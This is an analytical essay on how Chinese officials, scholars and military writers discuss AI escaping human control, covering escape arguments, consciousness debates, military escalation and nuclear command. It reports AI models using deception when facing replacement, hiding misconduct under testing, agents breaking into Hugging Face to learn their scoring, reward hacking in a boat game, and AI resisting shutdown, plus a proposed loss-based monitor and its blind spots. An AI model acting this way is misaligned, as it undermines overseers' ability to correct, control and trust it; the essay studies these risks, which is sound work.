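None of the six risks Chen lists is about AI escaping human control, and the term 失控 ("loss of control") does not appear in his account of them. It is also absent from the essay's opening, which Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reproduces. These two passages show how he ranks the dangers, but the term could still appear among his proposed countermeasures, so a researcher would need to search the whole essay before recording zero mentions.

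Some of the risks Chen describes do involve machines acting with little supervision. On cyberattacks, he writes of a new stage in which attack and defence are fully automatic and AI fights AI. He names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of the change. But the actors he fears are "some countries and organisations" that use such models against China's critical infrastructure. On social governance, he worries that automated decisions make it hard to tell who is responsible, which would be a problem even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted.

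Both officials also discuss OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became popular in early 2026 and that Chen calls by its nickname, "the lobster". Wang lists it as an example of an agent with too many permissions. Chen discusses it under espionage, because outsiders could take over its permissions remotely and users' data could leak. In his account, users may lose control of the agent to other people.

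A researcher could summarise these two lists with very different numbers:

- One of the two lists mentions escape, so the share of documents is 50 per cent.
- One of the eleven risks includes it, so the share of risks is 9 per cent.
- If the topic is "uncontrollability" as Nan Jiang defines it, which includes behaviour beyond human understanding, Chen's reference to algorithmic "black boxes" could count as well. The share of documents would then be 100 per cent.

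All three figures are defensible if the researcher explains what they measure. The result depends just as much on which texts the researcher chooses. The Ministry of State Security's notice of 5 August described an AI model that had lost control and fled. A researcher who treated that notice as the ministry's view would record a clear mention of escape, while one who used the minister's list instead would record none.

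### One speech or a hundred articles

How often these texts raise loss of control is a poor guide to policy. The Lancaster paper warns that its 140 articles do not represent the Chinese military's official position, even though many of the authors are officers. One sentence in a speech by Xi or a briefing by the regulator may carry more authority than a hundred journal articles, and is probably better evidence for predicting regulation.

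Journal articles are more useful than official texts for finding out what specialists think. Reporting the two kinds of text separately avoids the need for a single score weighted by authority. There is no sensible way to choose the weights, since a speech by Xi might count for as much as ten ministerial essays or a thousand.

Counts are most useful for showing change over time, provided the method stays the same. A count would probably show a rise in the second half of 2026, but a monthly chart could not separate the effect of Xi's speech on 17 July from that of OpenAI's admission a few days later of the Hugging Face break-in.

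Dates and wording can help show why a text raises loss of control. Wei, Zhou and colleagues published their commentary on 19 July, before OpenAI's admission, and quoted Xi's sentence, so they were following the speech. Wang's briefing refers to the incidents, and the broadcaster's report of it does not mention Xi. Li Zhengwei repeats the regulator's phrase but applies it to hijacked agents. Only Wang's briefing is clearly a sign of growing concern about AI escaping control, though all three would look like signs of it on a chart.

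Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. Of the 189 American passages that Siddiqui and colleagues extracted, 161 came from executive-branch documents, and Biden's order was a major source. President Trump has since rescinded the order, and his administration has tended to avoid the word "safety". A new count limited to policies still in force might therefore find much less American concern about loss of control, even if American researchers were as worried as before.

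A low count can also reflect an institution's job. Chen's ministry deals mainly with spies and other adversaries, so an AI system that escapes by accident does not fit easily into his list. The omission suggests that he did not consider escape one of the main AI threats for his ministry. It is weak evidence about how likely he thinks escape is, and weaker evidence about the views of the regulator that published his essay.

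## What Chinese scholars argue about AI escaping control

A few Chinese engineers, security specialists and philosophers have tried to explain why an AI would escape human control. Their reasons need examining because even an accurate count of the texts that mention this risk would not show whether it is well argued, and the Framework lists the stages of an escape without explaining why one would begin. These scholars disagree most about what would drive a machine to escape. Several expect machines to become conscious, which is the weakest part of their case, though most of their argument does not depend on it.

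### Three sources of danger

*针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (Liu, Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2021), a paper on machines that people cannot control, sets out where the danger of general AI would come from. Seven researchers wrote it, including Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had lectured the Politburo at its October 2018 study session on AI. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work under a project on AI safety and 自主可控 ("self-reliant and controllable").

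The researchers trace the danger to people's inability to explain how the models work, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the possibility that a general AI could have an "autonomous consciousness" (自主意识) that people cannot control. They conclude that humanity may face major security risks and should prepare for them.

The first two premises are well supported, but on their own they explain only accidents. A model that nobody understands can misread a scan, and a faulty chip can crash a power station's software, without either system trying to escape human control. The possibility of escape comes from the third source, which has the least evidence behind it.

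Liu and colleagues also propose assessing a general AI by its capability, motive and behaviour, and this proposal doesn't depend on the AI being conscious. Suppose an agent can copy itself to another server, has a task that a shutdown would interrupt, and has already tried to edit its own permissions. An assessor would have reason to worry on all three counts. An agent with the same abilities but no task that outlasts the conversation would be less worrying. Motive is the hardest of the three to assess, because a system may behave well while somebody is watching in order to pass a test. The researchers call for explainable models, which would help with this.

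Most of their other remedies also concern the system's values and motives. They propose strictly limiting its basic values during research, then selecting its motives and giving it human values when people put it to use. The abstract lists no way to contain a system whose values turn out to be wrong.

### Machines that set their own goals

Wang Yanyu, who studies the history of science and technology strategy at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had rejected the appeal to consciousness a year earlier. In *人工智能风险研究* (Wang, 2020), he writes that an AI that "awakens" and sets out to control humanity is more a philosophical idea than a scientific one, and cannot be built. He cites the neuroscientist Pu Muming (Mu-ming Poo), who holds that brain research cannot yet explain how biology produces consciousness.

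Wang replaces the awakened machine with what he calls "strong AI2", a system that can change its goals or form entirely new ones and then act on them. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. AI systems already learn, partly improve themselves, and behave in ways their designers did not intend.
2. AI researchers treat more autonomy and self-improvement as the ultimate aim of their field, and few will give up a line of work for ethical reasons.
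3. Given enough time, systems that generate their own goals will therefore probably appear.
4. Ethics codes, company promises and diplomacy cannot hold this process back.
5. AI may therefore get out of control and even threaten human safety.

Wang supports the first step with a long list of incidents, which he groups under 失控 ("loss of control"). They include a robot that crushed a technician at a German car plant in 2015, the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, and the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in Ethiopia after its software overrode the pilots. These are cases of faulty or badly used automation, in which no machine had formed a goal.

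His most useful example is a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI researchers trained an AI to score points. The AI found that it could score more by circling in one place than by finishing the race, so it kept circling while its boat caught fire and hit others. This supports his claim that learning systems surprise their designers, but it also shows that his definition of strong AI2 is stricter than it needs to be. The AI pursued the goal it was given, which was a poor substitute for what the researchers wanted. A more capable system could do serious damage in the same way, so the argument that AI could escape control does not depend on machines setting their own goals.

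Wang then lists seven routes to strong AI2, and the evidence for them is uneven. He writes that in 2017 Google's AutoML could invent new AI systems entirely outside human control, but it searched for network designs that engineers had asked it to find. He also cites Promobot, a Russian robot that twice tried to leave its laboratory in 2016, though many journalists suspected a publicity stunt. Later developments give much stronger support to another of the seven, recursive self-improvement. In 2026 AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies, and the third version of the Framework warns about such self-improvement.

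### Why governance might fail

In the fourth step, the most original part of the article, Wang concludes that researchers' ethics give way when states or companies have enough to gain. In 2018 more than 2,400 researchers signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later, at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, the United States, Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed formal negotiations on fully autonomous weapons. Google left a Pentagon project after its employees protested, but Amazon and Microsoft kept seeking military customers.

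He draws the general explanation from Liu Yidong, a Chinese scholar who has written since 1999 about 致毁知识, knowledge that can be used to cause ruin. Liu describes four dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, competition leads people to keep making big mistakes. In the high-speed train dilemma, those mistakes are hard to correct. The double-edged sword dilemma is that a technology's benefits cannot cancel out its harm, and the magic ring dilemma is that even a minor figure or a robot can now make an enormous mistake. Liu also argues that AI could endanger humanity well before it surpasses people at everything, by producing ruinous knowledge or by outwitting people in a contest.

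This explains why people might build a dangerous system even if many of them see the danger, but it is less convincing as proof that they will. The governments in Geneva refused to give up weapons they expected to control. They might be more willing to restrict a system that threatened its owner as much as the owner's enemies, if they believed the threat was real.

When Wang argues that governance fails, he mostly means that voluntary ethics fails. He counts more than 70 sets of AI ethics rules and complains that most of them have no clear limits or penalties. On that reading, his argument is a case for binding law, and it doesn't contradict his call for more governance through red lines for research, fines, withdrawn funding and criminal prosecution. China still has no binding law that deals specifically with escape.

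### Planning for a Chernobyl

Weng Chunlu, the doctoral student at the Central Party School, argues that because AI could escape control and nobody can predict how it will develop, planners should treat the worst case as certain to happen. He reasons that the advances that make modern societies richer also create new dangers, as nuclear power did at Chernobyl. He sees two added difficulties with AI. People cannot reconstruct its reasoning, and it can act too quickly for them to intervene while small errors grow into large ones.

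This scheme centres on AI escaping human control. Weng defines the worst case as the collapse of values, technology and social order that would follow, but he does not explain how the escape would cause it.

Weng's conclusion is unreasonable if taken literally, because a government that treated every imaginable catastrophe as certain could not decide which one to spend money on. It makes more sense as a rule for engineers. The designers of a nuclear plant build a containment vessel on the assumption that the core will melt, even though they don't expect it to. Some of his measures follow this model, such as a physical cut-off that works independently of the software and a simple offline system that can keep a city's water and electricity running.

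Others would be hard to carry out. He wants monthly audits of any model that can write code by itself, which by the end of 2026 would cover almost every leading model. He also wants the detection of extreme risk anywhere to trigger a freeze on functions in similar systems worldwide. Washington and Beijing would have to let each other trigger shutdowns of their own AI systems.

Chernobyl is a better analogy for AI accidents than for AI escaping control. The reactor exploded during a safety test after operators had disabled some of its protections, and the emergency shutdown briefly increased the power. This supports Weng's demand for several different safeguards instead of a single switch. But an AI system that resists shutdown, unlike a reactor, may look for a way around each safeguard in turn, so several of them could fail for the same reason.

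The difference matters for his most striking proposal, to mark AI with a rule that loss of control means self-destruction (失控即自毁). He expects the rule to make a system restrain itself before it escapes control. But a threat of destruction can only deter a system that prefers to go on existing, and that preference also gives it a reason to disable the mechanism. The physical cut-off avoids this problem because it works regardless of the system's preferences, at least while the system is still running on the hardware being cut off.

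### Escape as a problem between states

Qi Haotian, an international relations scholar at Peking University, leaves escape out of his scheme. In *超越二元论* (Qi, 2025), he asks why countries cooperate on some uses of AI and compete over others. He thinks the answer depends on how much harm a use could do and how easily people can identify the risk in advance:

| | Easy to identify | Hard to identify |
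|---|---|---|
| Severe | Joint controls, even between rivals | Arms races and confrontation |
| Mild | Shared development | Wary distance and some decoupling |

Qi argues that a hidden danger makes each side suspect the other, whereas a visible one gives both something definite to guard against, and that both have more to lose when the danger is severe. His severe risks include military accidents, infrastructure failures and large data leaks. He uses 失控 ("loss of control") mainly for weapons and for conflicts that get out of hand. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell on loss of control over AI only in his survey of earlier research.

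By his definitions, escape is a severe risk that is hard to identify, because it could be catastrophic and might develop through long interactions that pre-release tests would miss. The theory therefore predicts that fear of escape would push countries into a race.

That prediction may be wrong, because Qi expects races where each side fears that the other will gain an advantage, and an AI that nobody controls gives neither side an advantage. Governments might still race if each trusted its own engineers and doubted the other's. The theory also gives some reason for hope, because if better tests made escape easier to identify, it would move into the category where even rivals have a reason to cooperate.

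Qi's scheme classes AI in nuclear command as easy to identify and some other military uses as hard, but a nuclear system's errors are not obviously easier to foresee. He may be working backwards from the outcome, since governments have agreed more about nuclear command.

Li Yan, of the think tank CICIR, starts by asking how AI becomes a matter of national security. Li separates understanding why AI affects national security from the practical work of protecting national security, and calls the practical work 安全化, or "securitization". Li uses the term for designing and controlling a process that builds up the state's ability to act, whereas Western scholars usually use it for how officials persuade an audience that something threatens its survival and justifies exceptional measures.

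The argument is that recognising a danger does not protect anyone, so the state needs the capacity to respond. This applies to almost any danger, so it does not help the state choose which ones to prepare for. A ministry could build excellent defences against foreign hackers and still be unable to stop a model in a Shanghai laboratory. Li's abstract does not mention escape, and the control it discusses is control of the state's own process. To include escape in the scheme, someone would first have to show how it affects national security in particular, but scholars who write about escape mostly discuss what it means for humanity.

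### Zeng Yi's case for slowing down

The argument with the most prominent publisher is Zeng Yi's. Zeng is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. *People's Daily* printed a conversation between him and Peng Fei, one of its commentators, as *为何全球关注超级人工智能* on 9 January 2026. China Daily published English excerpts in February. His argument runs as follows:

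1. Superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and be close to a living thing, with a consciousness of its own. People would find it hard to understand and harder to control.
2. If its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could turn the difference into a catastrophe.
3. It would learn from online data, which record a great deal of bad human behaviour.
4. The usual method of teaching models human values, which relies on people's feedback, probably won't work on it.
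5. Safety must therefore come first, even if development has to slow down a little.

Peng objects, sensibly, that earlier technological revolutions also caused alarm and that people eventually learned to manage them. Zeng replies that superintelligence could have a mind of its own and so cannot be compared with any earlier tool. He adds that current models have used deception when they faced replacement and have hidden misconduct when they detected that they were being tested. He argues that this should make people worry even more about superintelligence.

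The argument depends mostly on the second and fourth premises. Zeng does not explain the fourth in the interview, but the reason is straightforward. Training on feedback works when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a system designs a bridge or a drug that no human expert can evaluate, people may reward whatever looks good. Evidence from current models does not show that deception increases with intelligence, but it gives more support to the weaker claim that a cleverer system would be harder to catch.

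China Daily's English excerpts from Zeng, *Superintelligence development* (2026), present a weaker version of his case. They omit the passage on deceptive models, which is his best evidence, and the sentence in which he calls failed alignment and 失控 (loss of control) the core risks. They keep his speculative claim that superintelligence would be conscious.

Zeng wants safety to be like a gene that nobody can delete or override. He also hopes that superintelligence will develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism on its own, because values imposed from outside may not hold. These aims can conflict, because an AI with its own conscience might decide that a human order to shut down was wrong and refuse it. Humans would then have lost control of the AI even though it meant well.

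### From shutdown to contract

Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, focuses on superintelligence as a subject more than the other authors here do. In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang, 2025), he distinguishes the "existential problem" that philosophers discuss from the "ontological risk" discussed by social scientists and the "catastrophic risk" discussed by scientists. "Ontological" here refers to a change in the basic way people exist, which could happen without anybody dying. Escape from control fits most naturally under catastrophic risk, the kind for which Yang reviews remedies.

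Yang finds fault with most of the remedies. He reports that Yoshua Bengio's "scientist AI", a system meant to explain the world without pursuing aims in it, often strikes people as too idealistic. He also objects that "superalignment", the attempt to align systems smarter than their makers, requires the weak to defeat the strong, and that feeding models synthetic data until they degrade is controversial. Yang proposes that a superintelligence should take "humans as ends" as its highest principle. When people order it to shut down, it should do so without talking them out of it or copying itself.

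This describes the behaviour people want but does not explain how to produce it, so it faces the same difficulty as superalignment. The principle also doesn't always lead to that behaviour. An AI running a hospital's ventilators, for example, would have a reason to refuse a sudden order to switch off if it treated the patients as ends.

By 2026 Yang's position had moved from obedience towards negotiation. He led the Fudan report *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) for the Shanghai conference in July. The report defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) partly by first-person experience and a tendency to preserve itself. It builds on Yang's claim in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025) that superintelligence would be a new agent and an "other", a break with earlier AI rather than a continuation of it.

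The authors argue that ordinary risk management relies on clearly bounded dangers, estimable probabilities, and people who stay the same while managing the risk. Superintelligence would remove all three, because it would reshape the people who live with it. They call the result "spherical risk", after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's idea that humans always live inside shared spaces, or "spheres". They conclude that people should make a contract with the machine instead of trying to master it.

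The Chinese version of the report lists 失控 (loss of control) with misuse among the ordinary risks of using AI as a tool. The report thus treats loss of control as a less serious risk, and its greatest concern is a change in the relationship between people and machines. Its main example is an American man who became attached to Google's Gemini chatbot in 2025 and later killed himself. His father has sued Google. Whatever the court decides, the case involves a chatbot that the report itself describes as unconscious. It is evidence that existing AI can change how people think and feel, so it hardly supports the report's claim that the old methods fail because superintelligence is a break with what came before.

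The authors want a superintelligence and a human who refuses all AI enhancement to have equal votes on the contract's terms. They argue that an unequal contract would be a command, that commands depend on force, and that humans would have far less force than the machine. The deeper problem with the contract is that if humans are that weak, the machine has no more reason to keep an equal contract than an unequal one. Thomas Hobbes, whom the authors discuss, thought that agreements needed a power strong enough to enforce them. Equal votes would also let an AI vote against its own shutdown, which is hard to reconcile with the report's promise that humans will keep the final decision.

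The practical proposal is more modest. A monitoring program would compare a working model with a reference model as each predicts the next piece of text. At each step *t* it would subtract the reference model's prediction loss from the working model's, and add up the differences:

ε = Σ (working model's loss at *t* − reference model's loss at *t*)

If ε passed a threshold that people had set, the system would stop and a logic program would examine the case. If an action was both required and forbidden, such as breaking down a door to save someone inside, the program would flag the conflict and send it to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, scientists and members of the public.

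Stopping when rules conflict is a good idea. But ε measures how badly the model predicts text, and prediction error is a poor sign of an ethical problem. An unfamiliar dialect could set off the alarm, while a model copying itself in a routine way might not. The committee would also learn of a conflict only from another AI's description. The paper sets a target of detecting at least 90 per cent of conflicts but doesn't explain how to count the ones the system missed.

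Some Chinese scholars reject the whole subject. In *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* (2026), Yang answers colleagues who regard superintelligence as a new sales pitch or a form of entertainment. He accepts that media stories about it can do harm, but thinks that dwelling on them misdirects the discussion and hides what superintelligence would mean for human existence. This does not really answer the sceptics, because an event can be hugely significant and still never happen. CGAIG, the Fudan centre behind the report, replies by pointing out that Bengio and two leading figures from OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman, consider superintelligence a real problem, as do the scientists who called in October 2025 for a pause in developing it. Their opinions are worth something, though Sutskever and Altman have both raised money on the promise of building it. Yang's group called its first report, in April 2025,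 *超级智能：少数派报告* ("Minority Report") because it thought most people did not yet share its view.

### Foreign sources and Chinese ones

Most of these authors rely on Western writing to describe what a machine might do. Wang cites Norbert Wiener, Vernor Vinge and Bostrom, and summarises Bostrom's scenario in which an AI improves itself, prepares in secret and then acts openly. Weng cites Bostrom and *Concrete problems in AI safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, on how a badly specified goal can mislead a cleaning robot. Zeng mentions research on deceptive models without naming it.

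These scholars use Chinese sources more often to explain how societies respond. Wang takes his account of failing governance from Liu Yidong. Weng takes his theory of modern risk from the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, but his proposed response draws on Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels. He suggests that some people in vital jobs should live entirely without AI, so that no machine could learn how they think. He admits that this is close to science fiction.

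Yang and colleagues quote the oldest sources. One is the *Book of Changes*, in which frost underfoot is a sign that solid ice is coming. The other is a story from the philosopher Han Fei about the physician Bian Que, who tells a duke that he has a disease in his skin, then in his flesh, then in his stomach. The duke refuses treatment each time. When the disease reaches the marrow, Bian Que leaves because he can do nothing more.

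The authors match the stages with ethical guidance, some compulsory measures, stronger institutions and finally law. The story is an effective argument for acting early. It fits escape less well, because an AI might hide its symptoms and because the authors expect superintelligence to arrive abruptly, rather than develop gradually like the illness. They also save law for the last stage, when the physician in the story has already given up.

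### Does the machine have to be conscious?

These scholars treat consciousness differently. Liu and colleagues see it as a source of danger. Zeng includes it in the definition of superintelligence, and Yang and colleagues include first-person experience. Wang excludes consciousness, and Weng and Qi build their schemes without it.

The argument that an AI system might escape control does not need to assume that the system is conscious. If a system is pursuing a goal, can predict that a shutdown would prevent it from reaching that goal, and can act to avoid the shutdown, then it has a reason to do so, whether or not it feels anything. A chess program protects its king, though nobody thinks it is afraid of losing. These premises do not prove that a real system would resist, since its training might give it a stronger reason to obey, or people might stop it, and assuming that the system is conscious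 would not rule out either possibility.

For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how a program scored them, and this motive would explain the attack equally well if they had no inner experience.

Part of the confusion comes from ambiguous terms. The American philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. Chinese authors use the equivalent term, 强人工智能, for AI with general abilities, and Liu and colleagues translate it as "artificial general intelligence". The Chinese term may still carry Searle's meaning. Zeng says in his interview that a model 意识到, "realised", that it was in a test, and the first two characters of that verb also form the noun for "consciousness". A model can detect that it is being tested, and change its behaviour, without having experiences.

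A system needs some information about itself to escape. It has to represent that people can switch it off, and perhaps where its files are. Researchers can test for this kind of self-awareness by asking a model about its situation or by checking whether it behaves differently in a test. If "self-awareness" in the Framework means this, it is a reasonable warning sign to list.

Consciousness in the fuller sense matters more to the remedies than to the risk of escape. Zeng hopes for an AI with empathy, which on most accounts involves feeling something. If an AI could suffer, people would also have a moral reason to hesitate before deleting it, and giving it a say in a contract would make more sense. But a person can think an AI might escape without settling these questions about how to treat it.

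Making the danger depend on consciousness also makes the argument easier for sceptics to answer. Gu Yekai's claim in *People's Daily* that AI has no consciousness is a serious objection to any version that requires a conscious machine. It doesn't apply to the boat in OpenAI's game, which kept circling for points while it burned, because that behaviour didn't require consciousness.

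## Human control and escalation in Chinese military writing

Chinese officers and defence engineers also write about losing control of AI. They fear losing control of a weapon, a decision or a war, and seldom mean an AI that escapes to pursue a goal. An army loses control of a weapon if a drone attacks the wrong ship and does not respond to the order to return. It loses control of a decision if officers still approve every strike but lack the time or information to do anything except agree. Two countries lose control of a war if each keeps responding to the other's attacks and neither can stop, even if every weapon on both sides works and would cease fire on command.

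A better off switch helps with the drone but does little for an officer who has eight seconds to decide. It also cannot end the war, because each commander can switch off only their own side's weapons.

### How a war could outrun its commanders

Chinese authors explain escalation mainly by speed. Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, found that the great majority of the Chinese defence scholars in his review feared that faster operations, and decisions delegated to machines, could make a conflict spiral out of control. The mechanism runs roughly as follows:

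1. Each side lets machines make some decisions, because people are slower and the slower side may lose.
2. One machine misreads something harmless and responds under rules that its commanders approved in advance.
3. The other side's machine detects only the response, which looks like an attack, and answers with something stronger.
4. The exchange repeats before anybody with authority understands how it began.

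Suppose two navies patrol a disputed strait with drones. Country A's software mistakes a turn by one of B's drones for the start of an attack and jams its radio link. B's software loses contact with the drone and responds by switching on a warship's targeting radar. A's software treats a targeting radar as the last warning before a missile, so it fires first. Ninety seconds after the turn, B's ship is burning and its missiles are flying towards A's battery. The duty officers on both sides have just read the first alert and need a few more minutes to reach an admiral.

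People's reaction time divided by the time the machines take per move gives roughly the number of moves that pass before people can step in. If people need four minutes and the machines make a move every twenty seconds, twelve moves pass. The fight in the strait took four moves, so at those speeds it would have ended before people could step in.

All the software in this example operated as instructed. Either admiral could have switched off a system at any time, but with a missile in the air, that would have left their own side defenceless. A rule that a person must approve every shot would have stopped the exchange at the radar stage if both navies had followed it. In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an exchange between American and Chinese experts, former Pentagon official Colin Kahl proposes that both countries pledge to follow this kind of rule when their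 forces meet in peacetime.

A version of this problem occurred in financial markets during the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs sold to one another so quickly that share prices collapsed within minutes. An automatic five-second pause on a futures exchange helped end the fall. The exchange could impose the pause because it had authority over all the traders, but nobody has similar authority over two navies.

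No one knows how likely such a war is. Sisson writes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of any kind of AI-powered military crisis. In *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Chinese-language survey of the debate, Zhu, Feng and colleagues mention researchers who concluded from war games that AI would make crises escalate too fast for people to control. Zhu, Feng and colleagues also report the opposite view, that armies are cautious and will be slow to trust AI with anything important. They complain that most people on both sides argue from theory and have little evidence.

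Drones may even make some crises easier to stop, at least when leaders have time to think. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump had hours to consider a retaliatory strike and called it off, saying the likely deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

### Two reviews of Chinese defence writing

The most detailed evidence on what Chinese defence specialists think comes from Bresnick's work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), he read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and studied 59 of them closely. Twenty of the 59 came from authors affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), 16 from the defence industry and 12 from civilian universities. Most of the rest gave no affiliation.

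Many of these authors doubted that AI could make value judgements or tell soldiers from civilians, and they worried that it would fail outside the conditions it was trained in. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data. Some of its naval data is still on paper. Authors also pointed out that exercises lack the intensity of real fighting, so a system could first face real combat in the middle of a crisis, when a mistake like the one over the strait would matter most.

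Chinese military writers expected autonomous machines to replace many soldiers and to work closely with those who remained. Yet some feared that officers would reject advice that a system could not explain, while others feared that officers would rely on it too much. Distrust wastes the speed that the army bought the system for, but human approval adds nothing if the officer trusts the system completely.

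Controllability was a small part of the discussion. Bresnick's table of typical concerns gives eight examples about explainability, four about predictability, three about reliability and two about controllability. These are illustrations, so they don't show how many articles raised each concern. He chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles to military AI, so concern is more common in them than in the literature as a whole.

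For the escalation study, published three months later, Bresnick reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles. Almost every article that dealt with escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control. Authors at the National University of Defense Technology expected large-scale military use of AI to add to the "uncertainty and uncontrollability" of crises. Others wrote that autonomous systems might push the two sides towards "infinite escalation".

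These authors depart from older Chinese doctrine. Chinese strategists have written at length about "war situation control", the skill of steering a conflict through planning and technology, and official PLA guidance from 2013 treated measured escalation as a possible way to achieve political aims. On that view, a risky interception of an American aircraft can be a sensible way to apply pressure, because China can choose when to ease off. China loses that choice if software on either side may respond unexpectedly. The authors differ less from older doctrine on nuclear war, which Chinese theorists were already less confident of controlling.

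The two reviews probably draw on many of the same articles, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other. Neither set of articles is official guidance, and Bresnick saw no sign that Beijing would soon change how it manages crises. During the 2023 balloon incident, Chinese officials did not take the American defence secretary's calls. A telephone line would be too slow to help in the first ninety seconds of an incident in the strait, but it might keep the incident from escalating into a larger war afterwards.

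### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

Chinese specialists agree most clearly about human control of nuclear weapons. Su and Yuan (2023) reviewed Chinese writing on the subject in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, an annotated bibliography for the European Leadership Network. They found what seemed to be a general consensus among policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that AI should only assist command at the strategic level, and that people should make the final decision however capable AI becomes.

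The quoted authors still see many uses for AI, such as spotting an attack sooner, predicting where an enemy will deploy its weapons and protecting communications from hackers. One group writes that more autonomous launchers are technically achievable, and that the main obstacles are reliability, legal and moral opinion, and the military's trust. These are reasons to delay such launchers as well as to reject them, and better engineering could remove some of the obstacles.

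Keeping a person in charge of the launch does not give that person more time to decide. Su and Yuan quote Chinese authors who warn that AI could shorten the time for a decision, that an enemy could corrupt the data behind a warning, and that people would find it hard to intervene when an automated system raises a false alarm. For example, a president might have six minutes to respond to a system that reports incoming missiles with 97 per cent confidence. The president would make the decision, but with only one screen to consult, would have no independent way to check whether the missiles were real.

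AI could also make leaders afraid to delay a nuclear launch. China relies partly on mobile missiles that are hard to find. If AI helps an enemy find them, Chinese leaders may fear losing them unless they launch quickly. Several papers in the bibliography make this argument about nuclear powers in general, though others argue that better information could be stabilising because it could reduce the danger of surprise. China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first should give its leaders more time, since they can retaliate after an attack. However, the Pentagon has reported that China is moving towards launching on warning of an attack, which would remove much of that time.

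Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In China, Zhu and colleagues had already suggested in March 2023 that the two governments could agree not to hand nuclear command and control to AI. They were sceptical of American assurances on the subject because the United States was adding AI to aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs.

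The Lima statement has the same gap, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning systems that inform it. Neither side can check the other's compliance. In the exchange led by Sisson, Kahl suggests adding a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS calls the Xi–Biden understanding a valuable precedent for agreement between rivals. The two governments could discuss the understanding in an official dialogue on AI, which their leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), another CISS publication.

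Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese contributors to the same exchange, argues that a promise of "human control" is not enough, because in many systems the person nominally in charge gives only formal approval and has little real chance to intervene. He wants governments to be able to show that their control is real. One test would be how often operators reject the machine's advice in exercises where some of it is wrong.

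### What Beijing has promised about weapons

In its statement of 11 March 2026, the Defence Ministry attacked American policy. A journalist had asked about reports that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow unrestricted military use of their technology, and that American forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. The spokesman, Jiang Bin, replied that letting AI influence decisions about war too much and giving algorithms power over life and death would erode ethics and responsibility, and could lead to technology getting out of control (技术失控). He added that the disaster in the American film *The Terminator* could become real.

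China's Ministry of National Defense published the reply in Chinese and English. Both versions say that people must lead the military use of AI, but Jiang adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control" only in the English version, *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*. The added clause closely resembles a sentence in China's 2021 position paper on military AI, so a translator may simply have used the familiar wording. The position paper also called for people to be able to suspend such weapons at any time. Neither document explains which weapons are "relevant".

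China has been more precise at the United Nations, where states have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a convention on conventional arms. In papers from 2018 and 2022, it described the weapons it considers unacceptable by five features:

- They carry enough force to kill.
- They act without human intervention or control throughout the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
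- They kill regardless of conditions and targets.
- They learn by themselves and expand their abilities beyond what people expected.

If a ban applied only to weapons with all five features, it would cover almost nothing an army would want, because armies have little use for a weapon that attacks anyone and cannot be stopped. A drone swarm that chooses its own targets would remain legal if somebody could recall it. China's 2022 paper, which Su and Yuan quote, accepts weapons with "a high degree of autonomy" as long as they are always under human control.

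There is a reasonable case for a narrow definition, because ships already carry automatic guns against incoming missiles and a broad ban might outlaw those guns. But a ban using this definition would not prevent the fight over the strait, since both navies could stop their systems and neither system attacked indiscriminately.

The definition is unlikely to become law soon. A UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although more than 100 states had pressed for new law. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), all 128 parties to the convention must agree to anything they adopt. That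 rule would also let China insist on its own definition in any later text.

### Chen Yixin and the demand for speed

Five weeks after the Defence Ministry's statement, in April 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay in *Qiushi* that lists five uses of AI in the war with Iran: combining intelligence, assisting decisions, identifying targets, supporting combat and shaping what people think. He wrote that these uses had shown the world AI's enormous influence on future warfare and even on human civilisation. Jiang had treated American military AI as a warning about lost control, but Chen treated it as evidence of how much is at stake in the technological contest.

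In the full Chinese text, he therefore calls for faster progress in AI research, industry and applications to break foreign "blockades", and for the state security agencies to use AI to modernise their own technology. He asks officials to assess and prevent the risks of frontier technology, but does not specify any risk from AI itself. He does not use the term 失控 (loss of control) or call for human control of AI.

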